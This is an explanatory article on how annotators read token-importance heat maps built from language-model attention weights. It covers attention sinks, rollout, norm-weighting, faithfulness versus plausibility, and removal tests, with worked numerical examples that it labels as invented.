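# How annotators inspect token importance and attention weights in language models

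## What annotators see and what the numbers mean

A token-importance display colours each word in a text according to a number that estimates how much the word mattered to a language model's answer. Researchers use these displays to look for faults in models, and professionals use them to decide whether to believe a prediction. The numbers often come from attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, because the model computes them anyway. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's answer.

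Suppose an annotator sees a simple screen. The top line shows the context, "The bridge opened in 1932", which is the passage the model received along with the question. Below it are the question, "When did the bridge open?", and the model's answer, "1932". In the passage, the word "1932" has a dark orange background, "opened" has a paler one and "bridge" has a faint tint, while the backgrounds of "The" and "in" are almost white. Text coloured in this way is called a heat map. The annotator rates how important the word "1932" was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7.

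Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied how people read colour shading on words, regardless of what the shading measures. Each of 50 crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don", and rated one word in each. Schuff and colleagues drew the scores behind the colours at random instead of taking them from a model, so even a worker who read every colour correctly would learn nothing about any model.

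### Tokens, heads and the attention formula

A program first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. "1932" might be one token or two, but the bridge example treats each word as one token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly with information from other positions, which it gathers through attention. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and attention weights.

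*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design and named it the transformer. The half of the model that reads the input had six layers of eight heads, so each pair of positions had 48 attention weights. The bridge screen shows only one number per word, so somebody has picked a head or averaged several before the annotator sees it.

A single head works as follows. At the position where the model is about to produce its answer, the head computes a query vector, *q*. For every position it can draw on, it computes a key vector, *k*, and a value vector, *v*. It compares the query with each key by a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A large total means that the key fits the query well. The head divides each total by √d, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, and passes the results through a function called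 softmax, which raises *e* to each number and divides by the sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1:

$$w_j = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

With *d* = 64, the size Vaswani and colleagues used, √d is 8. The table gives invented dot products for the five words of the passage and leaves out the question to keep the sum short.

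| Word | q·k | Divided by 8 | *e* to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| bridge | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.084 |
| opened | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.230 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| 1932 | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.624 |

The head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, with 62 per cent of the vector at "1932", 23 per cent of the one at "opened", and so on. An attention weight is defined as a share in this average, so calling it "importance" adds a claim that is not part of that definition.

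Without the division by √d, "1932" would take over 99.9 per cent of the weight in the table. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of *q* and *k* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so vectors with more entries give more extreme scores. They suspected that extreme scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which makes training difficult.

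Because the weights are shares, their size depends on the number of tokens. A weight of 0.05 is a quarter of an even share in a five-token text and twenty-five times an even share in a 500-token text. A weight also belongs to a position, whose vector can combine information from several words. After a few layers, the vector at "1932" already contains information from "opened" and "bridge", so a head that attends to it draws on all three. Some positions, often the first in the text, receive large weights regardless of their meaning and are called attention sinks.

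Models that generate text from left to right set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. In the bridge example, the passage comes before the question, so "1932" in the passage cannot attend to the question. A display meant to explain the answer needs the weights from the position where the model produces the answer, because that position can attend to both the question and the passage.

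A large attention weight on a word does not settle whether the output depends on that word. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares attention with the effects of interventions inside a model, and reports that attention indicated causal importance fairly well for whole layers but poorly for individual heads.

### Input words and answer words

The bridge screen shades the passage. A display can also shade the answer, but the colours then usually mean something different. If the model had replied "The bridge opened in 1932", the first four words would repeat the question and only "1932" would answer it.

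Weights on answer words come mostly from work on uncertainty, where researchers want a single measure of how certain a model is of its reply. The simplest methods average the uncertainty over all tokens in the reply. The drawback, described in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), is that this average rises whether the model is uncertain about the fact or only about how to phrase it.

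*MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by giving more weight to the words that carry the meaning, such as "Mars" in "Mars is the Red Planet". The method masks one phrase of the reply at a time and uses a second model, built to grade answers, to estimate how much worse the reply becomes without it. These estimates are converted into coefficients that sum to 1. A token's final weight is the average of its coefficient and an equal share, which is 1 divided by the number of tokens in the reply.

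In the five-word bridge reply, if "1932" gets nearly all of the coefficient, its weight is 0.6 and each other word's is 0.1. The reply's score is the product of the token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If the model gave "1932" a probability of 0.5 and every other word 0.95, equal weights yield a score of 0.84, which looks fairly confident. The meaning-based weights yield 0.65, which is closer to the probability the model gave the year. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) contains an earlier version of this idea, in which a token's relevance is how much removing it changes the meaning. "Attention" in that title has its everyday sense, since the relevance score comes from a model that compares sentences.

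Weights of this sort describe only the text of the reply. Two different models that give the same reply to the same question get the same weights, even if one used the passage and the other ignored it. An annotator who sees "1932" in dark orange in the *answer* learns that the word matters to the reader, but not where the model got it.

The words of a response can also serve as input. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which words of a finished response matter most, so that training can concentrate on them. The researchers gave a model two responses, had it name the better one with a single letter, and read off the attention weights from that letter back to the words of both responses. These weights concern the model's verdict, and among the heaviest tokens were "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". Training with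 the weights improved the models on several benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues expressly avoid assuming that attention is interpretable. The weights had to be useful for training, which is a lower standard than explaining the verdict. The legend of a display has to name both the words that carry the scores and the output that the scores are about.

### Where a score can come from

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the most common form of highlighting as one importance score per input token and lists several families of scoring methods. Attention scores reuse the weights that the model computed while producing its answer. Gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a token's vector. Removal scores measure how much deleting, masking or replacing the token changes the output. A second model can also supply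 the scores, by imitating the first model on inputs similar to the one being explained or by rating the words directly.

These methods can give different results for the same five words. In the table, "opened" has a weight of 0.23, but the model might still answer "1932" without that word, since "The bridge in 1932" offers few other answers. An annotator cannot tell from the orange shading which method produced it. Researchers cannot always choose the method, because companies that sell access to a model through an interface do not expose its gradients or attention weights. For such models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points to methods that alter the input and observe the output, which require a lot of computation when the output is long.

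Whichever method computes them, single-token scores also cannot show how tokens interact. The word "bridge" occurs in both the question and the passage, and this match may lead the model to the right sentence, but colouring each "bridge" does not show the link between them. Sun therefore treats scores for pairs of tokens, or pairs of phrases, as separate forms of explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

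Any heat map can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A heat map is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the model relied on.

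The bridge map, with "1932" darkest, looks very plausible but may be wrong. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and a model that saw this fact often enough in training might give that year to a question about a bridge without using the passage at all. The map would then wrongly suggest that the answer came from the passage. An accurate map can also look implausible. Suppose the model has learned a crude rule of copying whatever follows the word "in". An accurate map would shade "in" darkest, and most annotators would call it nonsense. It would still be more useful than the plausible map, because annotators could use it to predict that the model will answer "Sydney" when the passage reads "The bridge in Sydney opened in 1932".

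Changing the passage might separate these cases, while studying the screen more closely will not. If the passage reads "The bridge opened in 1947" and the model still answers "1932", the answer did not come from the passage. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used this principle in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave five open models passages that contradict what the models had learned, such as one that places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. The answer "Ankara" indicates that the model used the passage, and "Newport" that it used memory. They then measured how well the five highest scores in the passage predict which source the model had used. Scores from one attention head in the last layer left about 91 per cent of the uncertainty, as did a widely used gradient method. The largest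 of these models had about 7 billion parameters, and other ways of extracting attention may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat the bridge map as proof that the model used the passage.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether a map is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the map. That seems right for ratings like the one on the bridge screen, but people can still design experiments in which the source of the answer is known by construction, as Sun and colleagues did. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation loses something by simplifying the model, so the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

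An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Sun therefore lists utility, whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, as a third property alongside the other two.

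Annotators can also misread a faithful score. Schuff and colleagues found that word length influenced importance ratings, even though the colours showed importance directly. An annotator might misjudge "in", for example, because its two letters make a small patch of colour. A better score would not fix this error, which comes from the display or how the annotator reads it.

### Who uses the displays

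Researchers were early users of these tools and often need little from them. Rücklé and Gurevych (2017), in *End-to-End Non-Factoid Question Answering*, built an interface where a researcher types a question and sees the top-ranked answers with words highlighted by attention weight. Hovering over a word shows its exact value, and a second view sets two models side by side. In one comparison, one model concentrated its weight on a few words while the other spread it over many similar segments. *DeformAr* (2025), a tool for examining models that find names in text, has a similar view for comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Such a comparison can be valid even if attention weights don't faithfully explain a model's answers, because it shows that the weights changed, even if nobody knows yet how the change affected the answers.

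The annotators who judge explanations are usually crowdworkers or students. Their ratings can show that one display is easier to read than another, or that one method's highlights look more sensible. But the ratings can't be used to verify the scores themselves, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg give.

Misleading explanations are most dangerous for experts who are checking a prediction. The interface in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) runs inside Epistemonikos, a database of medical research that many physicians use. It shows a physician the study type that a model has assigned to a paper and the paper's abstract, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. The physician then chooses a label and comments on the prediction and the highlighted words. A physician may accept the model's label because the map looks sensible, which does harm if the map is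 unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

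## Turning attention into one weight per token

BERT-base, a 2018 model used in many studies of attention, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 144 attention weights for each pair of positions. There is more than one reasonable way to reduce these to one shade per word, so two people can show an annotator different maps for the same model, passage and answer.

### Positions, layers and heads

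The annotator first chooses which position to read the weights from. A model that generates text predicts each token at the position just before it, so the weights that helped produce the answer "1932" are at the last token of the prompt. The weights at the position of "1932" itself help predict the next token. A program that looks up the weights "at the answer" can easily be off by one position.

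Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much the choice of step matters in translation. They trained a German-to-English model, matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, and compared the matches with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 47.7 per cent with weights from the step that outputs the English word, and 29.8 per cent with weights from the next step, where that word is the input. The average over all layers was about 68 per cent in both cases, so the better result also depended on picking the right layer.

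Each token in an answer has its own set of attention weights. If the model replies "The bridge opened in 1932", averaging over all five words mixes the weights for the year with those for four words that repeat the question. To map attention for the date, it makes more sense to use only the weights from the position that produces "1932".

Some researchers start from the question instead. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, study vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their score for a token *j* in a given layer is

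$$a_j = \frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in Q} w^{h}_{i,j}$$

where *H* is the number of heads, *Q* is the set of question tokens and $w^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j* from position *i*. Anyone with the model can reproduce this number once they know the layer. But it describes how the model processed the question, before it had produced any answer, and a legend that presents it as the reason for the answer would be wrong.

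How well attention weights reflect each word's importance can depend on the layer they come from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this change with their ranking by attention averaged over heads. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 in the first layer, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. In the upper layers the weights were almost uniform, probably because every position's vector already held information from many words.

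Researchers also have to combine the heads within a layer. They usually take the mean, which preserves the sum of 1 but can hide one relevant head among many irrelevant ones. The maximum over heads keeps that head visible, but it rises with the number of heads and is no longer a share of attention. Researchers can also learn from data how much each head should count.

### From averaged weights to colours

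Suppose the bridge passage begins with a special token, written here as [start], which many models place before the text. The table gives invented weights for two heads at the position that produces the answer, and again omits the question. The last two columns give the colour strength if the program divides every mean by the largest one.

| Token | Head A | Head B | Mean | Colour with [start] kept | Colour with [start] dropped |
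|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [start] | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 100% | not shown |
| The | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3% | 10% |
| bridge | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.055 | 9% | 28% |
| opened | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 13% | 38% |
| in | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% | 25% |
| 1932 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 33% | 100% |

"1932" has a mean weight of 0.20 in both versions, but it gets a third of full colour when the calculation includes [start] and full colour when it doesn't. An annotator rating the word's importance from 1 to 7 would probably rate it differently in the two maps, although the model is the same. Hiding [start] on the screen but keeping it in the calculation makes every visible word look pale for no apparent reason.

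The order of the steps can also change the ranking. If the program averages the heads and then drops [start], "bridge" ranks above "in". If it first drops [start] from each head and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, head A has more influence on the average, because only 0.30 of its weight was on words. The means are then 0.133 for "in" and 0.130 for "bridge", so "in" ranks higher.

The next step merges word pieces. If the tokeniser splits "1932" into "19" and "32", with mean weights of 0.12 and 0.08, their sum is 0.20 and their average is 0.10. The sum is the natural choice because attention weights are shares, and a word's share is the sum of its pieces' shares. However, summing favours rare and long words, which tokenisers cut into more pieces. Averaging removes that advantage but changes the map. With [start] dropped and "1932" at 0.10, "opened" rises from 38 to 75 per cent of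 full colour. For pieces of a word in the *answer*, the program should average the weights, because each piece has its own complete set and adding two sets would give a total of 2.

Dividing by the largest weight guarantees that one word in every text gets full colour. Suppose that in another item [start] has a weight of 0.99 and the five words share the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as in the table. With [start] dropped, the two maps are identical, although the passage received 40 per cent of the attention in one and 1 per cent in the other. Printing the weight on the dropped tokens beside the map would reveal the difference. Applying a different colour scale after the division would not, because the division has already removed that information.

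### Why the first token takes so much weight

The 0.60 on [start] is a typical attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives an extreme amount of attention but carries little information. In BERT, the sinks are mostly the special tokens that mark the start and end of a segment, along with full stops and commas. In Llama and similar models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads.

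The best-supported explanation for the first token's large share of attention is that softmax forces the weights of a head to sum to 1. A head that responds to dates, for example, still has to distribute a total weight of 1 in a sentence without a date. During training, models learn to place that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the output. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. In support of this explanation, Su and colleagues describe a version of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head's weights sum to less than 1. With this change, the first token's share fell from 65 to 3.3 per cent.

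Sinks may have other functions. A sink adds nearly the same vector to a head's output at every position and for every input, so it works like a learned constant. Another account is that sinks prevent the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar as layers mix them. These accounts are compatible, and Su and colleagues treat them as descriptions at different levels.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produces its sink. Every query vector in GPT-2 includes a learned query bias that is the same at all positions. The model also adds a vector to each token to encode its position. At the first position, the first layer turns this position vector into one with a few extremely large entries, and the key computed from the result lines up with the query bias. Every later position therefore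 gives the first one a high score, whatever the text is about.

The researchers then disabled the parts one at a time on 300 short texts. The first position normally received 0.563 of the attention from the second half of the text. Removing the query bias reduced this to 0.251, and replacing the first position's place signal with the second's reduced it to 0.017. Erasing the content of the first token left it at 0.561. In a model of this kind, the sink forms at the first position whatever token is there, so if a program feeds in the bridge passage without a [start] token, "The" is likely to get the weight. A display would then have to either show "The" as the most important word or leave a real word out of the map.

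The same circuit can't explain sinks in every model. Sinks also appear in models without query biases, in models without the feed-forward blocks that transform the place signal, and in models without any place signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a method for removing sinks may work in one architecture and fail in another.

Automatic detection of sinks is also unreliable. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) compared two published criteria in a model that processes video, audio and text. One typically found a single sink per layer, while the other marked most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks, including image tokens for the object the question was about. A display that used the second criterion to remove sinks from its maps would also remove those image tokens, which are evidence for the answer.

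### Correcting a map for sinks

Dropping [start] from the bridge map assumes that the model takes nothing important from it. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar assumption in October 2026 on ten vision-language models, where a few image tokens, often on irrelevant background, can receive at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. Seven of the ten had strong sinks of this kind, which held 24 to 81 per cent of that attention.

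The keys of the image sinks point in the same direction as the key of the text sink, which in most models is an early token like [start]. The researchers edited the image sinks' keys to remove this alignment. In the four models that have strong sinks and let every layer attend to the whole input, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention was never on the object the question was about, but afterwards it was on that object in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model.

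The object came first only because the sinks no longer outranked it, and its own attention did not increase. In the same way, removing [start] from the calculation triples the colour intensity of "1932" but leaves its weight at 0.20. A corrected map can therefore support claims about how the remaining words rank, but not the claim that the model attended strongly to "1932".

Corrected maps can still be more useful. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose which part of an image to enlarge and show to the model again. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged part missed the relevant object in 78 per cent of cases when chosen with the raw map and in 10 per cent when chosen with the corrected one. This is good evidence that the corrected map locates the object, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the object is also where a person would expect the model to attend.

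In the Gemma-4 models, most layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, so image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike the other image sinks, these have value vectors of ordinary size, and the model uses what they contain. The edit changed the output of these models, in one case substantially, and did not clean the map. Anyone who drops sinks from a display should therefore first check that their value vectors are small in that model.

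Even a sink with a small value vector can matter to the model. Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent, and a second model's accuracy on another set fell from 51.7 to 37.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues probably got a different result because they left the text sink in place to absorb the freed attention, while Yoo and colleagues disabled the main sink.

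A large share of attention on the sink is also a poor reason to leave a head out of the average. Yoo and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the combined score on two tests of hallucination. Two of the heads put about three quarters of their attention on the sink, but removing one raised the score by 1.4 per cent, while removing the other lowered it by 3.9 per cent.

### Models with weaker sinks

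Some newer models hardly have this problem. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that multiplies each head's output by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the query. When a head has no relevant token to attend to, the gate can shrink its output directly, so the model no longer needs a sink. This design reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 among the models that use it. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate shared by all heads still leaves 30.1 per cent on the first token, and the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens, shorter than some current models accept.

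GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned number to the softmax denominator in each attention head. This number acts like an extra token that isn't in the input and can absorb unneeded attention weight.

Maps from these models look cleaner, but the weights need different handling. In a gated model, a head's weights still sum to 1 when its gate is at 0.01, so a plain average over heads counts that head as much as any other, although it contributes almost nothing. Multiplying each head's weights by its gate before averaging corrects this. In a model with the extra number in the denominator, the visible weights sum to less than 1. If that number equals the sum of all the other terms, every weight is half what it would otherwise be, and a display that divides by the largest weight hides this difference.

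### Attention rollout

The methods so far treat a weight on the position of "1932" as a weight on the word itself, but the vector at that position soon includes information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original input.

Rollout has to account for the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention heads, so that part of the content stays where it was. For each layer *l*, the method averages the heads into one table of weights $W_l$, mixes it in equal parts with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for content that stays in place, and multiplies the layers together:

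$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R_l = A_l\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The row of $R_l$ for the position that produces the answer contains one score for each input token, and the scores sum to 1.

In the bridge example, suppose the mean weights come from layer 2, and that in layer 1 the position of "1932" gave "opened" a weight of 0.40. The halved weights are 0.10 in layer 2 and 0.20 in layer 1, so the path from "opened" through "1932" to the answer contributes 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. A second path, in which the content of "opened" stays in place in layer 1 and the answer position attends to it in layer 2, contributes 0.0375 × 0.5, or about 0.019. Rollout adds up all such paths, including the first, which raw attention leaves out.

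On the singular-or-plural task, rollout in the last layer correlated at 0.71 with the removal test, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from each word to the output. Its correlation in the last layer was 0.70, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified the sentiment of sentences, the correlations with gradient scores were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low to justify a display.

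Both tests used models in which every position can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that generate text from left to right, both methods will favour the first tokens, and that users should correct for this first. If every layer gives [start] a weight of 0.60, as in the bridge example, rollout halves this to 0.30 and moves 30 per cent of the remaining score to [start] at each layer. None of it moves back, because the first token can attend only to itself. After 12 layers, all the other tokens together hold 0.7^12, or 1.4 per cent, of the score. Many current models have more than 12 layers, so uncorrected rollout is a poor choice for them.

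Rollout has lasted longest in work on images. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes its spread from text to vision models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to models that look for product defects, and notes that rollout does not depend on which class the model chose. In the bridge example, it would give the same scores for why the model preferred "1932" to "1947" as for why it preferred "1932" to "Sydney". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method more cautiously still, defining "influence" as only what the multiplied weights encode, not what happens to the vectors inside the model.

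### Norm-weighted attention

Rollout keeps the weights and ignores the vectors that they multiply. A weight of 0.70 on a vector of almost no length contributes almost nothing, which is why a sink can dominate a map without dominating the output. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector instead. For a token *j* in one layer, the score is

$$s_j = \Big\lVert \sum_h w^{h}_{j}\, f^{h}(x_j) \Big\rVert, \qquad f^{h}(x) = (x\,W^{V,h} + b^{V,h})\,W^{O,h}$$

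Here $x_j$ is the vector at the token's position, and $f^h$ turns it into what head *h* would add to the output if it gave that token all of its weight. The matrices *W* and the vector *b* are learned parameters. The formula sums over heads before taking the length, because contributions from two heads can point in opposite directions and cancel.

In head A of the bridge example, suppose the transformed vector has a length of 0.1 at [start] and 2 at "1932". The contributions are then 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. "1932" contributes about four times as much as [start], although its weight is less than a quarter as large.

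Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For the token that separates segments, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. Frequent words also had short vectors, but their weights had almost no relation to frequency. A norm-weighted map of the bridge passage would therefore probably show "The" and "in" paler than a map of raw weights would. In the translation experiment, using norms lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent, which falls between the rates of two standard alignment programs (28.4 and 21.0).

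Later findings about sinks fit this account. Su and colleagues cite small value vectors at sinks in several families of language models. In the four vision-language models with strong sinks and unrestricted attention, Zhang and colleagues found that the image sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output, measured by vector length. The sinks in Gemma-4 have vectors of ordinary size, so norm-weighting would correctly keep them. Norm-weighting is therefore a better default than a fixed list of tokens to drop, at least where the researcher has access to the model's internal vectors.

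But a norm measures how much a token adds to one layer, not whether later layers use it, and it does not trace mixed content back to the input words. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues later included the residual connection and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, in the analysis. They found that mixing between tokens matters less in models like BERT than earlier work had assumed, because each token keeps much of its own vector. This suggests that rollout, which fixes attention's share at half, gives attention too much weight, at least in those models. A talk by Kobayashi (2024) covers extending the analysis to the feed-forward blocks between attention layers.

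### What a display has to disclose

Someone who wants to recompute the colours needs the exact model, the tokeniser and the full prompt, including any special tokens the software adds. They also need to know the starting positions, which layers and heads were used, how these were combined, and whether the program applied gates, norms or rollout. Finally, they need to know how special tokens and word pieces were treated, how the weights were scaled, and the order of the steps, since changing the order was enough to swap "in" and "bridge". Publishing the unscaled weights with the map lets others try different choices.

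Most of this can go in a methods note that annotators never read, so the legend can be short. For the bridge map, it could be: "Attention at the position that produced '1932', mean of heads A and B in layer 2. Start token (0.60) left out after averaging. Word pieces summed. Full colour = 0.20."

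## Testing whether the weights track what the model relies on

A legend lets other people recompute the colours, but it gives no evidence that the model would have answered differently without the darkly shaded words. The most direct test is to remove a word from the passage and run the model again.

### The removal test

Suppose the model gives the answer "1932" a probability of 0.90 after reading the full bridge passage. If the experimenter removes "1932" from the passage, the probability falls to 0.05. If the experimenter removes only "opened", it falls to 0.85. These probabilities are invented, like the weights in the earlier tables. Researchers usually report the fall in the logarithm of the probability:

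$$\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.05 = 2.89, \qquad \ln 0.90 - \ln 0.85 = 0.06$$

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.10 to 0.05. They also suit answers of several tokens, because the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer.

In the first attention table for this passage, "1932" had a weight of 0.624 and "opened" had 0.230. The removal test ranks the two words in the same order, but with a much larger gap. On the map, "opened" is coloured more than a third as strongly as "1932", but removing it causes only about a fiftieth of the drop that removing "1932" does. An annotator relying on the map would correctly identify "1932" as the word that matters most but overestimate how much "opened" matters.

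To score a whole map this way, researchers remove several tokens at once. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the *k* highest-scoring parts of the input are gone:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without its } k \text{ highest-scoring parts})$$

Here *X* is the input and *Y* is the answer. This definition comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which also introduces AT2, a way of learning better scores from attention weights. *ContextCite* (2024) had already used the measure to compare ways of scoring parts of a context. With *k* = 1, a map that ranks "1932" highest in the bridge passage scores 2.89, and one that ranks "opened" highest scores 0.06. Over many passages, the method with the larger average drop is better at finding the tokens that the answer depends on. Removing *k* random tokens gives the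 baseline, since removing almost anything from a short passage causes some drop.

The top-k drop depends on which words rank highest, not on how dark each one is. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* therefore describes a second check, which a map can fail even if it passes the first. This check treats the sum of the scores in any group of parts as a prediction of how much removing that group will matter. In the bridge passage, "bridge" and "opened" have a combined weight of 0.314, so the attention map predicts that removing both will do about half as much damage as removing "1932".

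Removing one word at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. Suppose the passage reads "The bridge opened in 1932, and the 1932 ceremony drew large crowds". The model can read the year from either mention, so removing one of them may leave the probability at 0.88. Each mention then looks unimportant, although removing both would lower the probability to 0.05. A low score for a single word therefore doesn't show that the model ignored it.

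### Correlations and shuffled weights

The dispute over attention began in 2019 with models simpler than transformers. In most of them, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then computes a weight for each word and uses the weights to average the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Annotators don't have to choose among heads or layers, but each word's vector already contains information from the words around it.

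Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested models that classify reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, and models that answer questions about CNN news articles and the short artificial stories in the bAbI dataset.

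For the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the attention ranking of the words with a removal ranking and a gradient ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A τ of 0.16 means that the rankings agree on 58 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The table shows average τ values for some of the tasks, with a range where Jain and Wallace reported the classes separately.

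| Task | Attention and removal, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
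| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The last column comes from a model without the recurrent network, in which each vector describes a single word. Agreement is much higher there, which suggests that the problem comes from mixing information between words before the attention layer. However, the simpler model answers questions much less accurately, so it isn't a good replacement, at least for that task.

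Kendall's τ is a harsh measure for this purpose because it counts every pair of words equally. The two-fact bAbI stories average 67 words. If attention and removal agreed perfectly on the most important word but ordered the other 66 at random, τ would be only about 2/67, or 0.03, even though an annotator who looked only for the darkest word would be right every time. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise and that the rankings may agree better at the top. But they argue that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and removal, which was still more than 0.2 higher on average than the agreement between attention and removal. This is good reason to think the weak correlations are partly real, but the top-k drop would measure more directly what the annotator wants to know.

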